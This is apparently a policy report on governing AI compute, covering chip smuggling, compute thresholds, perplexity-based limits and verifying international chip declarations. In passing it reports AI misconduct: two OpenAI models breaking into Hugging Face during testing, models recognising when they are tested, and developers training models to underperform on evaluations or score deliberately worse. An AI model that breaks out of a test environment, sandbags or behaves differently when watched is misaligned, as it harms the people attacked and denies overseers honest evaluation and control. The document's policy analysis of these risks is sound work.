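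Tom's Hardware quotes Nvidia's earlier position that "there is no evidence of chip diversion". On 3 December 2026, chief executive Jensen Huang told a Senate hearing that he now believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. Headlines collected in AIAIAI.FYI's *Chips & compute* report that Nvidia's general counsel also testified about blocking several Supermicro deals over concerns about the final users, and about a block on sales to Megaspeed in October 2025. The testimony largely settles whether smuggling happens but does little to establish its scale. It suggests that Nvidia's sales records and customer checks would be among the best evidence of that scale.

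None of these estimates includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad or lawful exports that haven't reached a data centre. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting Chinese approval for import. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so this stockpile is nearly as large as Epoch AI's estimate of everything smuggled in two years. A facility register wouldn't include these chips until someone installed them.

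### Unreleased models and split training runs

Nobody can count the models that developers don't have to report. The best available limit on their number is the amount of hardware that could have trained them, and Epoch AI notes that the leading AI laboratories do not use much of the world's AI compute. Most of the remaining chips probably run ordinary commercial services, but a government that watched only the famous developers would have little idea how those chips were being used.

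Training across several sites makes this harder. The invented run uses data centres about 16,000 kilometres apart. Epoch AI generally treats buildings as one data centre only if they are within about 10 kilometres of each other. A facility register would list the two sites as separate entries of 2,500 H100s each, with nothing to connect them.

Distance used to be a strong obstacle to training one model across several sites, because the chips must keep exchanging results. Suppose two sites train a model with 400 billion parameters, and each training step takes 20 seconds. Sending 400 billion updates of 2 bytes each over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 64 seconds, so the chips would spend most of their time waiting if they exchanged results after every step. If the sites exchange results only once every 100 steps, the wait falls to about 3% of the total time, though the developer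 may lose some quality or efficiency.

Developers already do versions of this openly. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several of its own data centres in 2023. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used computers on three continents to train a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. That run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1/330 of the hypothetical run, so it is weak evidence about training at the scale that concerns regulators.

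Splitting a run across data centres does not change an honest developer's obligations to the EU, because the 10^25 threshold applies to the whole model. But it weakens any rule that relies on data centres to report large customers. Each site in the invented case performs 10^25 FLOP, and with four equal sites each would perform only half that. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats large, decentralised collections of chips as a separate problem from undeclared work at known data centres. Its proposals cover only uses of thousands of chips for several months, which would include the invented run but not many smaller ones.

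### Compute used to run models

Thresholds based on training compute exclude any compute used after training ends. If the developer keeps its 5,000 H100s for another year to serve customers, the chips could perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, three times as much as the training run. The developer would not have to add this to its EU declaration.

The omission is becoming more important. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity as a whole. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) tracks "ownership, not usage", so it does not show how much of the world's stock of AI chips is training models and how much is running them. Showing that would require records of what the chips were doing.

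The US remote-access rule is a partial exception because it limits how much hardware a customer can use for either purpose, but it applies only to customers from restricted countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses compute without know-your-customer rules or something similar. Without such rules, the government also cannot know how the Emirati developer uses compute, and BIS has less reason to ask about that developer.

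### Incompatible units and secrecy

Suppose all the authorities agreed to pool their records of the invented run. They would first have to reconcile four different measures:

| Measure | The invented case | Relevant threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | About 40 million at each site | 12 million for US remote access | None, because the customer is not from a restricted country |
| FLOP | 2 × 10^25 | 10^25 in the EU; 10^26 in California | A notification in the EU and nothing in California |
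| Megawatts | About 3 at each site | 0.5 for the EU's energy database | None, because the sites are outside the EU |
| Annual revenue | Unknown | $500 million for California's heaviest duties | None, because the model is below 10^26 FLOP |

An official could not convert one column directly into another. Converting TPP to FLOP requires the running time and utilisation. Converting megawatts to FLOP also requires the chip model, because newer chips do more computing with the same power. Revenue has no fixed relationship to any of these measures. Customs records add a fifth unit, the dollar value of imported servers, whose prices vary widely. The data centres' billing records would supply most of the missing information.

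Confidentiality rules are another obstacle. Besides the limits on US licence files and the EU's energy data, the AI Act protects trade secrets. The Commission may share confidential information with a foreign regulator only if the two have an arrangement that guarantees adequate protection. Companies have good commercial reasons to want these protections and might report less candidly without them.

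Governments sometimes share information on request. Fortune (2025) reported that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country, and that the Malaysian trade minister said he had formed a task force to tighten regulation. Such a request works when one government already suspects something and has influence over the other. In the invented case, the AI Office might not know to ask Malaysia and Brazil.

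## Is training compute a sound basis for safety tiers?

Laws that use training compute to decide which models they cover are based on the assumption that models trained with more compute are more likely to be dangerous. That assumption was fair when governments settled on thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP in 2023, but it has become weaker since. Some of the leading models of 2026 fall below the higher threshold.

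### The case for compute as a first filter

*(Training) Compute Thresholds* (Heim, 2024) makes the standard case for compute thresholds, which Heim later expanded with Leonie Koessler. He would use compute to decide which models get a closer look, not to measure how dangerous they are. The results should then decide what else the developer has to do.

The main advantage is timing. Developers choose a model's size and training data before they start, so they can work out the compute in advance. For a model with 500 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens, the standard formula gives:

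6 × 5 × 10^11 × 4 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

The developer therefore knows, months before anyone can test the finished model, that training will pass 10^26 FLOP. Under California's law, as published in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it starts training a model for which it intends to use that much compute.

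Compute also tracks capability, at least among models built in similar ways. Research on "scaling laws" has found that a model's errors fall predictably as its training compute rises, though Heim notes that this holds for a given architecture and algorithm. A compute threshold is therefore harder to evade than a capability test. A developer that cuts compute usually gets a worse model, but it could train a model to do badly on a particular test without weakening it much otherwise. Heim also calls the link between compute and risk perhaps the most controversial part of the case for using compute.

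The third argument is that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP spares universities and small companies without a separate exemption, because hardly any of them can afford a training run that large. Heim assumes a price of $1.80 per H100-hour, which he considers optimistic. At that price and 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours and costs about $125 million, while a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $12.5 million. The threshold will spare fewer small developers as computing gets cheaper.

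### Algorithmic progress

Developers keep finding training methods, data and model designs that achieve the same result with fewer operations. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Their range was five to 14 months. If the trend continued, the compute needed for what took 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, when President Biden signed the first order to use that threshold, would have fallen a long way by October 2026:

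| Halving time | Halvings in 36 months | Compute needed in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 2.6 | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 8 months | 4.5 | 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 5 months | 7.2 | 6.8 × 10^23 FLOP |

On the middle estimate, a developer could now match a 10^26 FLOP model from 2023 using less than half the compute set by the EU's lower threshold. Extending the trend past 2023 is a guess, but even at the slowest rate, the compute needed would be well below the American thresholds.

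Heim answers that the largest developers benefit from better methods too. He, Konstantin Pilz and Nicholas Brown distinguish two effects of greater efficiency. More developers can reach a given capability, and those with the most compute can go further than before. New dangers should therefore usually appear first in the largest training runs. A compute threshold would catch those runs and give the government some time to prepare before smaller developers caught up. This is a good reply as long as the developers with the most capable models also use the most compute.

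### Reinforcement learning and compute used at run time

Developers train a large model in two main stages: pretraining, in which it learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for success. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), operations from both stages count toward California's threshold of 10^26. But the law counts all operations equally, even though an operation spent on reinforcement learning may add much more capability than one spent on pretraining.

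Some OpenAI models differ in capability despite having similar pretraining loss, the average error in predicting text. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of overall capability. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports that o3 scored 149 with roughly the same loss as GPT-4o. GPT-4.5, a larger model with a lower loss, scored only 137. These figures don't measure compute, but they suggest that a rule aimed at heavy pretraining would have covered GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

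Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's data that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from improvements made after pretraining, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. Pretraining began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the industry's best score on Epoch's capabilities index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincides with the shift to reinforcement learning, but the timing alone does not prove that the shift caused it.

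Compute used to run a finished model, which the training count omits, can also add capability. A language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it produces. For a model with 200 billion parameters:

A 1,000-token answer: 2 × 2 × 10^11 × 1,000 = 4 × 10^14 FLOP

A million-token answer: 2 × 2 × 10^11 × 1,000,000 = 4 × 10^17 FLOP

A model given more compute at run time may solve a problem that it could not solve with less, but it stays in the same safety tier because the tier is based on training compute. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in 2025 that this could undermine training thresholds, since a model that is safe with a little run-time compute may be dangerous with a lot.

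The effect has limits. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* examines OpenAI's charts for o1, which plot accuracy against compute on a logarithmic scale. A straight line on such a chart means that each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying compute by the same factor. If ten times the compute adds ten percentage points, the next ten points require a hundred times the original amount. Few companies would pay for that much compute to serve ordinary customers, but a government or a criminal group with one valuable target might.

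### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, and it can transfer a good deal of capability with very little compute. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples, mostly from its large R1 model, to train several smaller ones. One started from Qwen2.5-32B, a model with about 32 billion parameters that Alibaba had pretrained on 18 trillion tokens. The distilled version solved 72.6% of problems on a competition mathematics exam, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning directly to the same Qwen model, the result solved only 47%.

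DeepSeek did not publish a compute figure for the distillation, but a rough estimate is possible. If the samples averaged 5,000 tokens and the model went through them about three times:

Pretraining: 6 × 3.2 × 10^10 × 1.8 × 10^13 ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP

Distillation: 6 × 3.2 × 10^10 × 1.2 × 10^10 ≈ 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP

The distillation added less than 0.1% to the total, which stayed below every threshold in the main AI laws for powerful models. At Heim's price, the distillation would have cost about $3,000.

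The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 tried to address this by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. DeepSeek's small model would not have been covered even if its pretraining counted, since pretraining and distillation together come to about $4.4 million at the same price.

Distillation needs a capable model to copy, so a compute threshold can still catch the developer of the original. Rules tied to the threshold can also require that developer to watch for customers who collect outputs on a large scale. The threshold is much less useful for finding the copies.

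### Hooker's critique and adjustable thresholds

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, combined several of these objections in 2024. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, and that thresholds as governments had written them would probably fail. She cited small models that outperformed much larger ones, such as Meta's Llama 3 8B, which did better than Falcon 180B, a model released seven months earlier by a laboratory in Abu Dhabi. Their published sizes and token counts imply about 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 4 × 10^24 for Falcon, so Llama used roughly a fifth of the compute.

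Both models were far below the legal thresholds, so the comparison is little evidence of how well those thresholds work at the top of the compute range. But Hooker wrote before OpenAI released o1, and the success of reasoning models has since strengthened her general argument.

Hooker recommended thresholds that adjust automatically, combined with other measures of risk. Adjustment is feasible, since the EU can change its threshold without a new law and California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year. Deciding whether to raise or lower the thresholds is harder.

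One reason to raise the compute thresholds is to limit regulators' workload. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will have passed 10^26. They estimated how much AI compute would exist, then divided the share used for training among models of different sizes based on trends from 2017 to 2023. The forecast therefore does not account for the later shift to reinforcement learning.

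They also tested relative thresholds, which cover any model within a certain distance of the largest one at the time of its release. The number of models stays fairly stable under such a rule, although the uncertainty is wide. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's figures, gives about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the highest estimate as of early December 2026. Taking that as the largest model gives the following thresholds:

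| A model counts if its compute is at least | Median number of models a year | Threshold in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| About a third of the largest model's | 7 | 3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| A tenth | 15 | 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| About a thirtieth | 21–22 | 3 × 10^25 FLOP |

Algorithmic progress, on the other hand, is a reason to lower the threshold. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become safer when another company trains a larger one, but a relative threshold would still release its developer from the safety duties. Relative thresholds therefore suit duties meant to detect new dangers, while a known danger needs a fixed or falling threshold, or a direct test.

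### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Leading developers usually keep their training compute secret, but on 4 December Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish revealed that most of the Claude models the company had released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, some with considerably less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that these included models that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and said compute was a poorer guide to the frontier than many people expected.

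According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes reinforcement learning, so a broader count would not bring these models above the threshold. In a reply on the same page, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for exceptions. Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. The disclosure therefore shows that some models at or near the frontier fall below the thresholds in American state law, not that a developer can build the best model with less than 10^26 FLOP. Those laws could still cover the company because of its other models.

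McCandlish also said that reliance on a threshold of 10^26 FLOP had left the Hugging Face incident, the July break-in by two OpenAI models during testing, outside regulators' reach. If so, the threshold failed to catch the models involved in one of the most serious known incidents of the year.

Anthropic called 10^26 FLOP a starting point when it supported California's law, but since June it has recommended 10^25 FLOP for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes it trains more efficiently. If he is right, Anthropic is asking for a rule that would burden it, which makes the recommendation somewhat more credible. Limiting the rule to large developers also addresses Heim's concern about small ones, since many start-ups could carry out a training run of 10^25 FLOP.

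It is hard to establish how well compute predicts capability across the whole industry. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* describes a way to separate gains due to more compute from gains due to better software, by comparing models' capabilities with their training compute. But according to Our World in Data, about half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database, including many of the newest leading ones, have no compute figure. The known figures may be misleading if the most efficient developers are also the most secretive.

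Most likely, more compute still produces a better model within one company, but differences between companies are now large. GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute is more than nine times the level that most of the year's Claude models stayed below. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would allow for such differences better than 10^26 does.

### Capability, security and company size

Most AI companies' own safety frameworks sort models by what they can do. Anthropic applied its third safety level to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's 2025 framework has two levels, "High" and "Critical". Capability tiers need no adjustment for algorithmic progress or distillation, because they depend on a model's test results, however the developer achieved them.

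Capability tests have weaknesses that compute doesn't. Testers need a model to test, so results arrive after much of the training is over. Testers may also miss an ability that a determined user would discover later. Some models recognise when they are being tested. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects this awareness to increase. Under an international framework, several governments would also have to agree on the tests.

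Compute can help determine when to test a model. Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic repeated its full evaluations when a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold or after six months of improvements to existing models. Effective compute adjusts for better methods, so if a developer doubles its efficiency, 10^25 FLOP counts as 2 × 10^25. A company can sensibly use this measure internally, but a regulator would need the company's most valuable secrets to calculate it.

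In 2024 the research organisation RAND proposed a separate scale for security, with five levels of protection for model weights. The lowest defends against amateurs and the highest against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The appropriate level depends on how much damage a thief could do with the model. But developers need the protection during training, before they have full test results, and planned compute is one of the few indications available at that stage of how valuable the model will be to a thief.

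Another option is to regulate companies by size. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 basing duties on a company's annual spending on AI research and development. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that has no compute threshold and covers anyone who has spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model.

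A spending test covers reinforcement learning, experiments and models that a company uses only internally. It also avoids the question of which model crossed the threshold, which is useful when a developer updates its models every few weeks. But spending is a poor guide to which of a large company's models need attention, and the test would miss a small company that distils someone else's model. Spending would also be difficult to compare between countries, because state subsidies and private companies' accounts are often opaque. The FRONTIER Act bill combines spending with compute to get the benefits of both.

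### The tiers in *Keep the Future Human*

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed a more ambitious combination in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He grades systems on their autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system strong in all three would be artificial general intelligence.

| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
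| 0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on the risk and the use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approved safety and security plan | Stricter safety case, including proof that people can control the system and shut it down |
| 4 | More than 10^27 FLOP in training, or 10^20 FLOP per second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

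A safety case is a documented argument that a system's risks are acceptably low. The prohibition in the top tier would last until governments agreed by treaty to lift it.

A chess program that plays better than any human but can do nothing else is strong in only one property, so it would need no registration. Tiers based on properties are a clear improvement on a rule based only on the size of the training run. But the second and third tiers require developers to register or get approval before training, when they can only predict whether the model will be autonomous or general. A government would need some rule for deciding whose predictions to examine, and planned compute is the obvious basis for one.

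The top tier shows how quickly a fixed threshold can become outdated. Aguirre's training cap was well above any known model in early 2025, but the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is already 94% of it. Most of the year's Claude models used less than a tenth of the cap, so a developer with efficient methods would have plenty of room under it. The limit on run-time compute is more novel because it would restrict use, not just require a report. Its figure matches the cluster threshold in Biden's revoked order, about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision.

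### Limits measured by perplexity

In late November 2026 OpenAI proposed measuring progress in a different way. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should share a measure of how well their models predict text and use it in common safety standards. For a text of N tokens, it works like this:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(probability the model gave to each correct token)

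perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Log-perplexity is the same as pretraining loss. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower values of both are better.

Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it reflects better methods as well as greater scale. Two pretrained models with the same perplexity on the same text would rank equally, even if one was trained with a tenth of the other's compute.

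*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses the log-perplexity scores that OpenAI published for 13 models, measured on text from its own codebase. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity between about 0.70 and 0.68. A developer would cross that range in about seven weeks at the recent rate, compared with 11 months at the earlier one. Toby Ord has suggested that the sudden change in rate may be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test text was small.

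On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, turned the measure into a broader proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not say what the number should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

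Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but gave three reasons why loss alone makes a poor limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, as the comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 illustrates. A developer can also very easily make a model's loss score worse without weakening the model. And a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

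*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) illustrates the second objection with a hypothetical model that is very capable but never produces the letter Z. The model gives zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep discovering better algorithms while the limit held, and could then advance very suddenly once someone lifted or broke it. They would still support the limit if a competent third party supervised it, because a flawed standard could be improved later.

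Davidmanheim points out that log-perplexity is also hard to compare between companies, because Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage, with a total loss of 130, but one divides it into 130 tokens and the other into 195. Their log-perplexities are 1.0 and 0.67, so the second looks much more advanced. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove the difference, provided everyone used the same text. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily prepare a shared text.

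Kaplan also wants developers to track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic has begun to publish related figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, covering how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how it allocates compute. These measures relate much more directly to the dangers both companies describe, but almost all of them require access to a company's models or internal records. Compute is a cruder measure, but an outsider who knows how many chips a developer used, and for how long, can at least check whether the declared figure is plausible.

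### Which duties compute can trigger

Compute works best for duties that begin before anyone knows what a model can do, and for those where a mistake costs little.

| Duty | Is compute a good trigger? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Notifying a government before a large training run | Yes | The developer can calculate the figure in advance |
| Identifying customers who rent very large amounts of compute | Yes | Cloud providers already measure chip-hours |
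| Protecting the weights during training | Yes, as a minimum | Protection has to start before the test results arrive |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | In part | Efficient and distilled models need another trigger |
| Reporting serious incidents | No | A model below the threshold can cause serious harm |
| Limiting the use of AI in AI research | No | The risk depends on run-time compute and how the company uses the model |
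| Restricting or forbidding a release | No | The decision depends on the model's abilities and safeguards |

The threshold should also be lower for light duties than for heavy ones. A notification takes a developer only a few hours, so a government can accept many about harmless models. If Kumar and Manning's forecast is right, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would produce at most about 300 notifications by the end of 2028. A small office could handle that many notifications but could not thoroughly review the safety of 300 models, so it would have to choose which ones to review by testing what they can do.

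## How could one country check what another declares?

An entry in an international registry is only a declaration until someone checks it, and no one can tell from the entry alone whether an error is a mistake or a lie.

Suppose two rival states, A and B, agree to declare all their AI chips and every training run above 10^26 FLOP. State B declares a million H100s, split equally among 40 data centres. State A needs to know whether those chips are there, whether B has others, and what all of them have been doing. Checking that the declared chips are there is much easier than checking what all of B's chips have been doing.

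Baker and colleagues, whose study draws on 18 expert interviews, divide the problem into declared and undeclared uses of compute. For declared uses, country A has to confirm that country B's models came from the training B describes and have the properties B claims. For undeclared uses, A has to confirm that B's known data centres have no large amount of unexplained capacity and that B has no hidden data centres.

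### Counting the chips

State A can start with bookkeeping:

chips delivered = chips at declared sites + chips resold abroad + chips scrapped + chips in storage + unexplained chips

Country A can use factory output, sales and customs records to count the chips delivered to country B. A then subtracts the chips that B declares as in data centres, resold, scrapped or in storage, and the remainder is unexplained. If manufacturers delivered 1,050,000 chips to B, and B declares a million in data centres, 15,000 resold, 10,000 scrapped and 5,000 in storage, then 20,000 are unexplained. At 40% utilisation, 20,000 H100s can perform 10^26 FLOP in about 145 days, so a discrepancy of less than 2% is enough to hide a forbidden run.

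Ordinary errors could easily produce a discrepancy of that size. Faulty chips go back to the manufacturer, and owners throw servers away without telling anyone. B could also easily inflate its scrap figure, so A would want serial numbers and evidence of destruction. The method works worst if B makes its own chips. Outside estimates of Huawei's output already conflict, and A can't use a register to reconcile sales with production if nobody outside the country knows how many chips were made.

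Scher and Thiergart suggest finding out where the chips are at one point in time, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring the factories, and then keeping the chips under observation. They note that export controls make this easier because they concentrate AI chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to take part.

### Inspecting a random sample

Inspectors don't have to open every server rack in B. If a fraction f of the racks is misdeclared, a randomly chosen rack will be in order with probability 1 − f. The probability of finding at least one misdeclared rack in n random inspections is therefore:

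1 − (1 − f)^n

If chips are missing from 5% of the racks, 60 inspections give a probability of 1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95. At 32 H100s per rack, B's million chips fill 31,250 racks, and A would need the following number of inspections to have a 95% chance of finding a problem:

| Share of racks misdeclared | Chips in those racks | Inspections needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 59 |
| 2% | 20,000 | 149 |
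| 1% | 10,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | About 3,000 |

The number of inspections needed hardly depends on the total number of racks. Sixty inspections would work about as well for 300,000 racks as for 31,250, so sampling is attractive for a country with a very large stock. Small diversions take many inspections to find, but a sample of about 150 racks should detect the loss of enough chips to complete a 10^26 FLOP run within half a year.

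These figures depend on choosing racks at random from the whole country. Sixty random racks would be spread across about 31 of B's 40 sites, so A might prefer to save on travel by checking every rack at five sites. If B had removed chips from only two sites, that plan would have a 24% chance of including at least one of them. Inspectors also have to recognise misdeclared racks. If they notice only half of the ones they check, the probability of detection in the 60-rack example falls from 95% to 78%. B must also not have time to put chips back between the selection and the visit.

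The sample also comes from B's own list, so it cannot include a rack that B never declared, however many inspections A carries out. Sampling can show that declared chips have disappeared, but A needs other evidence to find undeclared ones.

Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections, backed up by cameras, could begin immediately. The technology is simple, but it is difficult to get the declaring country to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

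### Finding undeclared sites

If B has hidden 20,000 H100s, they need about 25 megawatts of electricity before cooling, about as much as 20,000 American homes use. Analysts could search satellite images, as Epoch AI does, and compare what they find with B's declared sites. Records from the electricity grid would help if A could get them. This would produce a list of suspicious buildings that inspectors could ask to visit.

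Even a single site of that size could escape notice, and splitting it into four sites of 5,000 chips would make it harder to find. Each would draw only about 6 megawatts, which an ordinary factory can use. Scher and Thiergart mention collections of about 5,000 chips as a possible way to carry out a large run covertly, and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres. This is one reason they would rather track chips than search for buildings. They also point out that chips are closer to the activity the agreement is meant to regulate.

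Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public information as supplements to stronger methods, and put more weight on what people might reveal. A secret data centre needs engineers, electricians and managers, any of whom might report it to inspectors or contradict a colleague in an interview. Intelligence agencies can also recruit sources, intercept communications and break into computers. These methods have long been used and need little new technology, but their chances of success are hard to estimate and depend on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

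Intelligence can also be hard to share with other members of an international agreement. State A may be convinced that State B has a hidden site but unwilling to explain how it knows, because doing so could expose a source. Other members would then have to trust A instead of B. An agreement that let A request an inspection of the site would give them evidence they could check themselves.

### Locating chips from a distance

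A chip can also help to report its own location. A trusted server sends it a signal and measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

maximum distance = round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2

A reply within 1 millisecond means the chip is at most 100 kilometres from the server. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip there would take at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur. An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer, because they can't make the signal travel faster.

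This works only if the reply really comes from the chip. Each chip identifies itself with a secret key, and anyone who extracted that key could fake the chip's location. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting the key the main security problem.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its location tool, Fleet Intelligence. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It covers more than 100,000 chips, compared with roughly 20 million leading AI chips worldwide at the end of 2025. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool uses data from the servers as well as communication delays. Nvidia will also continue to inspect customers'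 sites after delivery.

Nvidia's announcement gives no figure for the tool's accuracy. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that timing signals can locate a chip to within about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for mandatory location checks, gives a figure of about 50 miles (80 kilometres) and says a software update is enough to add the checks.

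Either figure is good enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not to reliably tell Singapore from the Malaysian data centres just across the strait, or one data centre from its neighbour. Location checks could therefore confirm the country in a chip registry's entry but often not the facility. Voltgrid News points out that they also can't identify the customer using the chip.

Older chips are a larger problem for now. According to Voltgrid News, only Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips support the signed reports that Fleet Intelligence relies on. That leaves out the H100 and H200. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or what will happen to companies that refuse.

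A tool run by an American company for American audits would also be unlikely to satisfy China. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security backdoors in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied there were any. To use such a tool to check each other, both countries would need to examine the software and help run the servers that measure the delays.

### The Chip Security Act

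Congress is considering whether to require such checks on exported American chips. House members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

The committee's version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be a tracker, but the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits and legal attestations as other possibilities. An earlier draft, published as the House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have accepted certificates from American companies that kept continuous control of their chips. That draft did not require a hardware-based tracker or a "kill switch" to disable chips remotely.

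Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the committee's version for calling its on-site audits "periodic". An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can rearrange the chips beforehand, so Rehman wants random or very short-notice visits. The objection is sound because the sampling formula is of little use if the owner can prepare for each inspection. The Commerce Department could fix this in its regulations without a change to the bill.

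Rehman also criticises the deadlines. The department would have two years to assess better mechanisms and could take another two before requiring them, so companies might not have to adopt them until four years after the law passed.

The part most relevant to an international registry is optional. Rehman notes that the department could keep a record of the location and final user of every exported advanced chip. The record would be a true chip registry, although it would omit chips used in the United States and those made by Huawei. Rehman wants it to be mandatory because it could later help verify a treaty.

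The administrative cost would be small. The Congressional Budget Office expects BIS to need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, costing a total of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. They would write regulations, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. Ten people could hardly also inspect hundreds of racks around the world each year, so exporters or chip owners would probably have to arrange most of the audits.

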